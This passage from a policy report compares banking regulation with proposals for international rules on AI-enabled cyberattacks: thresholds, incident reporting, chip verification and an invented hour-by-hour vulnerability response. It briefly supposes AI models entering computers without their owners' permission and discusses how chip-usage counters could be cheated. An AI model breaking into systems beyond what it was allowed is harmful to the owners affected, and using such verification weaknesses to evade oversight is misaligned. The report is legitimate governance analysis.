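The latest version, Basel III, has been harder to complete. Governments agreed on the first part in 2010, after the financial crisis, and on the last part in 2017, to apply from January 2022. They later postponed that date by a year because of the pandemic. By late 2025 most of the Committee's members had put most of the last part into force, but the United States had not. Britain had postponed its version until 2027, and the EU had done the same with the rules on trading risk. Both cited the American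 delay, as the old worry about competition had returned once memories of the crisis faded.

The Basel Committee can publish a bad grade but has little other leverage over a large economy. In 2014 it rated the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of its four grades, but European banks kept their access to world markets.

### What the Financial Stability Board added

The 2008 crisis spread through insurers, investment funds and securities markets as well as banks, and no international body monitored all of them. The G7 had created the Financial Stability Forum in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, but most of its members were rich countries. In April 2009 the G20's leaders replaced it with the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which includes China, India and Brazil.

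The Financial Stability Board brings together the separate bodies that write rules for banks, insurers and markets. Its members promise to let others review how they carry out agreed reforms. Since 2011 it has published a yearly list of banks whose failure would endanger the whole financial system. Banks on the list must hold extra capital once national regulators apply the requirement.

Some countries still implement international standards poorly. In October 2025, for example, the Financial Stability Board found gaps in countries' cryptocurrency rules, which let firms take advantage of the weakest rules.

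### What carries over to AI

These regimes succeeded partly because the activity had to pass through regulated companies, those that stayed out faced a market penalty, the founding group was small, and there had been a recent crisis. Some of these conditions also hold for AI developers and cloud providers.

| Condition | AI developers with closed models | Cloud providers | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
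| Regulated intermediary | Partly: they see every request, but few countries regulate them closely | Partly: they know who pays, but rarely have to investigate the customer | No, once a user has a copy |
| Market penalty | Weak, because others usually bear the harm | Possible, through access to chips | Almost none for users |
| Small founding group | Yes, but it would need both the US and China | Yes, outside China | No, because any capable developer can publish |
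| Recent crisis | Partly: attacks rose in late 2026, without one defining shock | The same | The same |

Cloud providers look most like banks. Ansari describes proposals for "know your customer" rules that would have providers check who owns a company renting large amounts of computing and what it plans to use the computing for. Providers could also issue warnings as a customer approached a set number of chip-hours, without reading the customer's data. The US government tried to introduce identity checks for foreign cloud customers under a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

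A customer that one computing provider turns away can go to another, just as a money launderer can try several banks. Checks on large customers would also miss most attackers, whose computing bills may be only a few hundred dollars. Such checks would therefore be more useful for identifying who is training a powerful model than for stopping someone from misusing one.

AI developers are better placed than banks to spot misuse because they see the requests, but the market penalizes them less for carelessness. A New York bank avoids a risky foreign bank because it could be fined for that bank's mistakes. A company that buys a chatbot from a careless developer usually loses nothing when a criminal uses the same model to attack somebody else. If an international body put that developer on a grey list, many customers would have little reason to leave. Fines or legal liability would have to provide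 that reason, as fines do for banks.

The founding group for an AI agreement could be small, since a few companies in the United States and China make most of the best models. But the founders of the Basel Committee were mostly allies, unlike the United States and China. The United States and Britain could also pressure Japan because Japanese banks wanted access to New York and London. Chinese developers would be harder to pressure, because they need American chips less each year and can publish an open-weight model without access to a foreign market.

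A crisis might bring governments together faster, but it wouldn't guarantee good rules. The Basel Committee began within months of the German bank Herstatt's failure in 1974, but its capital standard took until 1988. FATF published its first blacklist in 2000, 11 years after it began.

Downloaded models resemble the most decentralised kind of cryptocurrency software, which FATF's standards don't cover because nobody controls it. FATF relies on the exchanges and banks where people turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private computer may never deal with an AI developer or a cloud provider, but one who steals cryptocurrency still has to convert it into ordinary money. Anti-money-laundering rules can catch the thief at that point, whichever model he used. They offer no similar opportunity to catch an attacker who wants to shut down a hospital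 or make a weapon.

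## What would an international framework need, and which proposals could supply it?

Banks can't catch an attacker who only wants to shut down a hospital, so the hospital needs someone to find the software flaw before the attacker does, warn its staff and give them a patch they can install. An international framework therefore has to equip defenders as well as pursue criminals, which involves eight functions. The last column of the table gives the smallest group of parties that could make each function useful, though more members would usually make it work better.

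| Function | Main obstacle | Smallest group that could start |
|---|---|---|
| Shared threat assessment | Testers use different methods and budgets, and governments keep secrets | Two government testing institutes |
| Common definitions and thresholds | Governments disagree about the danger, and any number goes out of date | The same institutes and the developers they test |
| Protected exchange of information | Companies fear lawsuits and leaks, or that a rival will exploit what they share | A few developers and one cyber agency |
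| Incident reporting | A company that reports looks worse than a silent competitor | The US and the EU |
| Access to defensive tools | One government can cut off defenders in other countries | The US and one ally |
| Verification | Thorough checks can expose secrets | One developer and two governments |
| Consequences for non-compliance | Some punishments weaken everybody's defences | One large market, such as the EU |
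| Help for countries with few resources | Donors pay for benefits that go to everyone | A few donors and one regional response team |

### Agreeing on the danger

Two institutes could produce a shared threat assessment by running the same tests with the same computing budget. AISI's tests suggest that a run of 100 million tokens costs $85–230, so ten runs on each of ten models would cost $8,500–23,000. Building a good test is harder. AISI spent five months on its hardest network, so the institutes would save the most effort by sharing that work. They could publish joint findings every three months and say where they disagree.

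Thresholds need to work in two steps. Governments can first choose which models to test based on the amount of computing used in training, because a developer knows that amount in advance. The test results should then determine what the developer has to do. Belfield favours a computing threshold for the first step because governments often learn what a model can do only after training, when somebody could already have stolen it.

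His threshold of 10²⁶ operations already looks too high. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel revise the threshold regularly and lower it when a model reaches a known level of ability with fewer operations. For example, if last year's best model took 10²⁶ operations and an equally capable one now takes 3 × 10²⁵, the panel would lower the threshold to 3 × 10²⁵. The European Commission can already change the thresholds in the EU's AI law without the full Parliament's approval.

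Members also have to define an incident, which the United States and China have not done for their new channel. A simple definition would cover any case where an AI model gets into a computer without the owner's permission, whether or not a person told it to. Officials could then exchange warnings on the first day without proving who intended what.

### Exchanging warnings

Members could share details of flaws and attackers' methods through a small, secure hub. The hub should probably leave out customers' names at first, because these raise the hardest privacy and competition questions. Members would promise to use what they receive only for defence, and not to use a company's report against it in court.

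The promise about defence is hard to trust. In Britain, for example, the National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, an intelligence agency that has its own uses for unpatched flaws. The hub could reduce the temptation by sending governments only advice on protecting their systems and giving the full details only to the people writing the patch.

Incident reports need a deadline. A company that finds its model has entered someone else's system could be required to tell the victim and the victim's national cyber agency within 24 hours. Companies should also have to search their logs at least once a month, so that they can't avoid the deadline by not looking. Under these rules, if the search had found Anthropic's false tip, the Philadelphia police would have heard about it within about one month instead of two.

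The EU's AI law already requires developers to report serious incidents if they trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, as Ansari notes. But those reports go to European authorities, so they don't help a victim in Australia. In a May 2026 document called the Singapore Consensus, more than a hundred researchers from 13 countries asked for a wider system of shared reporting for serious AI-enabled cyber incidents, according to the Paris Peace Forum. An AI rule could also copy international aviation, which keeps accident investigations separate from decisions about blame, so that companies would have less to fear from reporting honestly.

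### Keeping defenders supplied

Five days after the American order of 12 June cut off Anthropic's newest models, Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, called the loss of access "a clear reminder of Europe's profound vulnerability". Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU* quotes her, in translation, as saying that access stopped "for 90 minutes". Fable 5 was still offline when she spoke, so she may have meant "within 90 minutes".

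The United States is unlikely to give up its power to restrict a dangerous model, but it might agree to delay the restriction for certain defenders. Each member could name a few hundred of them in advance, such as hospital networks, payment systems and the maintainers of critical software. If a government later restricted a model, the listed defenders would keep access for 30 days while officials sorted out the problem. An intelligence agency could still use a listed organisation as cover to keep access, so the government imposing the restriction would need the right to remove individual organisations from the list.

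Europe has something to offer in return. It accounts for a fifth of the global AI market and about a quarter of the leading American technology companies' revenues, according to figures from Lagarde in The Brussels Times' *ECB chief warns shifting economy defies forecasts amid AI and trade turmoil*. The alternative, building a self-sufficient chip supply chain in every major region, would cost more than $1 trillion upfront and raise prices by 35–65%, according to an estimate she cited. Smaller countries have much less to bargain with, so they would depend on larger members to extend the promise to them.

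### Checks, penalties and help

Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures for training compute, and that none has an independent technical way to check them.

Incident reports would be easier to check. An auditor could pick 60 accounts at random from those a developer has banned for serious attacks and see whether the developer reported each one. If the developer had left out one in 20, the auditor would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one omission. A second government could repeat the check without seeing the developer's models or its other customers. But this method can't find attacks that the developer never noticed, which is another reason to require log searches.

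Punishing a member is difficult because the obvious penalty, cutting it off from warnings, would leave its hospitals exposed and give attackers machines from which to reach everyone else. It would be better to keep sending warnings and patches but withhold privileges, such as votes or early access to other members' test results. A jurisdiction with a large market can go further by requiring developers to report incidents if they want to sell there. The EU could start this alone, although developers might respond by releasing their models there later.

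Help for poorer countries can start with the existing Common Good Cyber Fund, which pools contributions from an American charity and the foreign ministries of Britain, Germany, Canada, the Netherlands and Australia. It supports nonprofit groups that work on security, and its awards for 2026 should total at least $3.5 million, according to the Paris Peace Forum. Divided among the 680 open-source projects to which Anthropic had reported flaws by November, that would be about $5,100 each. A useful minimum would be a larger version of this fund and one regional team that can install patches and rebuild systems for countries without enough specialists.

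### Proposals that borrow from nuclear control

In her June speech in Venice, Lagarde called for global AI governance modelled on the agreements that limited the spread of nuclear weapons, according to The Next Web's *ECB’s Lagarde says AI could trigger financial crises* (2026). The article paraphrases this part of the speech and gives no details of inspectors, limits or members. She was probably not asking for a ban, since the article also quotes her as saying, "We cannot stop artificial intelligence, even with our sound regulations." Pascal Lamy, a former head of the World Trade Organization, made a similar comparison in October and also wants international agreements, according to LCP's *L’intelligence artificielle, c’est un peu comme la bombe nucléaire*.

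Lagarde's idea is attractive because even enemies signed the nuclear treaties. A banking crisis would hurt China as well as Europe, so both have a reason to limit the danger even if they agree on little else. But the nuclear bargain lets a few countries keep what the others give up, and Europe would be in a weak position under an AI version. The United States has 75% of the world's AI computing power, while Europe has 5%. By September, Lagarde was describing that gap as a bargaining chip against Europe and urging Europe to build its own AI, according to *Lagarde* (Stan, 2026). A treaty that froze the current distribution of computing power would make that difficult.

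Belfield proposes a much more detailed plan. An International AI Agency would write safety standards, check that countries follow them and share the benefits of AI with its members. A Secure Chips Agreement would give countries a reason to join, because only those that met the agency's standards could import large quantities of the most advanced chips. Fewer than 1 in 400,000 chips are this advanced, so ordinary electronics would be unaffected.

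The plan needs very few members at first, because the companies that make the essential parts are based in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A basic registry of chip owners could run on reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Refusing to sell would hurt even a country that had stockpiled chips, since chips become outdated within a few years.

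Inspectors could also check remotely where a chip is by sending it a coded question and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip moved 6,000 km further away would take at least 40 milliseconds longer to reply. Belfield puts the extra delay for a chip smuggled from Europe to China at a few microseconds, but light travels only about a kilometre in that time, so the test should be easier than he suggests.

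It is harder to find out how much work a chip has done. Ansari describes three designs:

- thousands of tiny security blocks spread across the chip, each of which stops working when its allowance runs out
- a separate processor in a sealed case that watches everything going in and out
- the counters that Nvidia's H100 chips already have

The blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100, but each is physically exposed. The sealed processor is easier to protect, but it creates a single point of failure and could slow the chip down. The existing counters are the cheapest option and the least secure against cheating, because engineers designed them to find faults and can access them through the chip's own software.

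Belfield lists several objections himself. The agreement would encourage smuggling. Countries that import many chips, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, might resent rules written by others. China would see the agreement as hostile, although, unlike the present export controls, it would offer China a way to regain access. He expects the agency to begin without China.

Chip controls also do little about the models that criminals already have. Belfield acknowledges that his case weakens if developers learn to do more with less computing power, and Kaplan's figures suggest that they have.

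### A framework convention or a system of ratings

A framework convention is a treaty that sets out general aims and procedures. Members add protocols, which are separate agreements with specific duties, as they become ready. Governments dealt with ozone depletion this way. The Vienna Convention of 1985 required little beyond research and cooperation, but two years later the Montreal Protocol set limits on the gases responsible. Its members can tighten existing limits by a two-thirds vote that binds all of them, so they don't have to ratify a new treaty each time the science changes.

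An AI convention could begin with duties that almost every government accepts, such as naming a contact point and helping to investigate attacks on hospitals. Protocols on incident reports, testing or access could follow, each with its own members. Countries that build no models would have a say from the start, which they wouldn't have under Belfield's plan.

Governments might sign a framework convention and then fail to agree on binding protocols. They adopted the UN climate convention in 1992, but its first protocol with binding targets did not take effect until 2005. The ozone treaties were easier to negotiate because a few companies made most of the gases and were already developing substitutes. An AI convention might at least set a deadline for members to vote on the first protocol, though it could not force them to approve it.

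Another proposal, made by Robert Trager and colleagues in 2023, is an International AI Organisation modelled partly on the financial body FATF and on the UN agencies for aviation and shipping. Belfield explains that it would certify whole countries, while the agency he proposes would monitor companies and data centres. Experts from other member countries could check, for example, whether a country has outlawed AI-enabled attacks, whether its police answer foreign requests and whether its developers test their models.

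This design deals with crime better than chip controls do. An assessment can cover how a government treats criminals who use downloaded models, and nobody has to find the copies. It also needs no inspectors with access to secret technology. But a bad rating may do a country very little harm, because AI companies' customers don't fear fines as banks do. Belfield points out that no non-proliferation agreement backs FATF or the aviation and shipping agencies. Members could add a penalty by linking ratings to chip sales, but then the countries that make chips would control the result, and the system would appeal less to other countries.

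### Testing before release

Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, wants governments to coordinate their testing of models before release. His colleague Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, also urges central banks to cooperate globally on AI. Coordinated testing is the quickest proposal to start, because British and American institutes already test models together. Testing is also most useful before release, when a developer can still add safeguards, give defenders a head start or decide not to publish a model's weights. After release, the developer can do only some of these things, or none.

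But a test is useful only if someone acts on the result. Suppose the British institute finds that a model can break into well-defended networks, but its American counterpart thinks the safeguards are good enough. The developer will probably release the model, since neither institute can stop it and every week of delay helps a competitor. Governments would have to agree beforehand which results require a fixed delay, perhaps four weeks for defenders to prepare. A Chinese developer outside the arrangement could still release a similar model during those four weeks, so coordinated testing needs China's participation sooner than most of the other proposals do.

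The Paris Peace Forum and CeSIA argue that governments can't build credible rules without independent evaluation. Most countries face threats from technology developed abroad and depend on its developers to explain those threats. The two organisations want funders and researchers to agree on a joint research plan, so that teams in different countries can repeat and build on each other's work.

There is a good case that the present funding system is fragile. For every $400 spent on making AI more capable each year, roughly $1 of philanthropic money goes to research on its safety and security, and very little of that concerns cyberattacks. Most of the funders are American or British. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, a research fund that had committed about $30 million to AI safety in nine months disappeared with it. The Hewlett Foundation's new programme, worth $100 million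 over five years, will help, since protecting critical infrastructure from AI-enabled threats is one of its priorities.

Better evidence alone won't make a government share a secret or a developer delay a launch. But independent researchers can test open-weight models without anyone's permission, so gathering better evidence is one of the few proposals that work better for these models than for closed ones.

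### Checks on customers and software agents

Arnold's recommendations in the RUSI paper start with banks and cloud companies. Cloud providers would have to identify customers who rent large amounts of computing power, and could be liable for carelessness. Arnold also wants "know-your-API" standards for AI agents that connect to financial systems through an API, the interface one program uses to communicate with another. For example, a bank might reject an agent's payment request unless a named person or company had registered the agent and accepted responsibility for its actions.

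Arnold wants FATF to change Recommendation 1, which requires countries to assess their risks, and Recommendation 15, which covers new technologies. Under both, countries would have to assess how vulnerable they are to AI agents that act by themselves. Each country would also create a secure store of transaction data, with names replaced by codes, where banks could look for patterns that none of them can see alone. Banks that used hard-to-explain AI models to detect evasion would get some legal protection, and regulators would try out compulsory mock attacks on banks' screening systems.

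Institutions that already have members, rules and inspectors could handle most of this. Registration would also give investigators an owner to question if an AI agent moved stolen money, even if that owner turned out to be a front.

The package reaches only attackers who use a bank or rent a lot of computing power. Liability might also lead cloud companies to drop customers in poor countries, as banks did. The data stores would be national, so banks in different countries still couldn't pool what they see.

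### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Functions it could serve | Members needed | Means of checking | Reach over open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagarde's non-proliferation model | Verification and consequences | The US, China and other countries with large data centres | Not yet specified | Probably only before publication |
| Belfield's agency and chips agreement | Thresholds, verification, consequences and some help for members | Five chip-making economies | Chip registry, audits and later inspections | Could slow the training of new ones |
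| Framework convention | Any of the eight, through protocols | Enough countries to bring it into force | Set by each protocol | Could oblige countries to prosecute misuse |
| International ratings | Definitions, consequences and advice to weaker countries | A few large markets at first | Expert visits and published grades | Could grade how countries police misuse |
| Bailey's coordinated testing | Threat assessment and thresholds | The leading developers' home countries, including China | A second institute repeats the test | Strong before publication, none afterwards |
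| Paris Peace Forum's independent research | Threat assessment | Funders and researchers in a few countries | Other teams repeat the work | Good for studying them, none for stopping them |
| Arnold's package | Information exchange, verification and consequences | FATF's members and the main cloud providers' home countries | FATF evaluations and audits | Only when a user rents computing or deals with a bank |

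None of these proposals guarantees that foreign defenders will keep their access to a model, although Belfield's agency would share some benefits. Only the framework convention has an obvious place for incident reports. But guaranteed access and incident reporting could both start with a short agreement among a few governments and developers, without new chips or a worldwide treaty. Together with a hub for warnings, joint tests and a fund, they would make up a minimal framework. Its members would still have to settle many details before they needed to use it.

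### Illustration: one serious flaw, hour by hour

The following case is invented. Five governments and four AI developers have signed such an agreement and pay for a day-and-night duty desk. The flaw is in an open-source program, maintained by two volunteers, that lets staff log in to servers remotely.

At hour 0, one developer's model finds a way to take over a server without a password. A security company reproduces the attack by hour 3, and the developer gives the flaw the highest severity score on the shared scale. Under the agreement, the finder's score stands until somebody corrects it, because members might otherwise spend the first day arguing about how serious the flaw is.

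**At hour 4,** the developer sends details of the flaw to the maintainers and the duty desk. The desk tells the five governments only that a patch for remote-login software should arrive by Friday. The governments had to accept in advance that their agencies would not get the details, because each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. They also had to promise not to delay a patch to protect a spying operation. That is probably the hardest commitment in the agreement, because one of them may already be using the flaw.

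**At hour 6,** one maintainer is asleep and the other is at work. The desk calls an engineer from a list and pays her to draft a patch. The maintainers agreed to this months ago, on the condition that they have the final say over their code.

**At hour 20**, decoy servers in two countries record attempts to use the flaw, which shows that attackers also know about it. The agreement requires secrecy to end after two independent sightings, so an hour later the desk publishes a temporary fix, switching off one login feature, and sends it to members and non-members at the same time. Without that rule, officials might have waited until a minister was available to decide.

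**Hour 22.** The remedy would lock out the engineers who run a national payment system, so its operator must either accept the risk or close the system. Closing it would leave banks in two other countries short of money by evening. The central bank has already named the official who decides and the foreign colleagues she must call first. She keeps the system open but disconnects it from the internet.

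**At hour 24,** one government suspects that the attackers are using the developer's model and restricts access from abroad. Listed defenders keep their access for 30 days, so a hospital network in another country can keep using the model to search for signs of a break-in. The developer checks its logs and closes two accounts. Another group is using a downloaded open-weight model, so it has no account to close, but the patch will work against that group too.

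**Hour 34.** The maintainers publish the patch. Attackers immediately study it, and within hours many more of them can use the flaw.

**By hour 106**, three days later, the first of two countries that each had 100,000 vulnerable servers has 12,500 left, because operators patched half of the remaining servers every day. The second has few security specialists and needs a week to patch half, so about 74,000 are still vulnerable. The regional response team can find them by scanning the country's networks and then call the owners. But scanning somebody else's computers may be a crime there, so the team can begin only if the government gave permission before the flaw was known. The donors must also have paid its staff by then.
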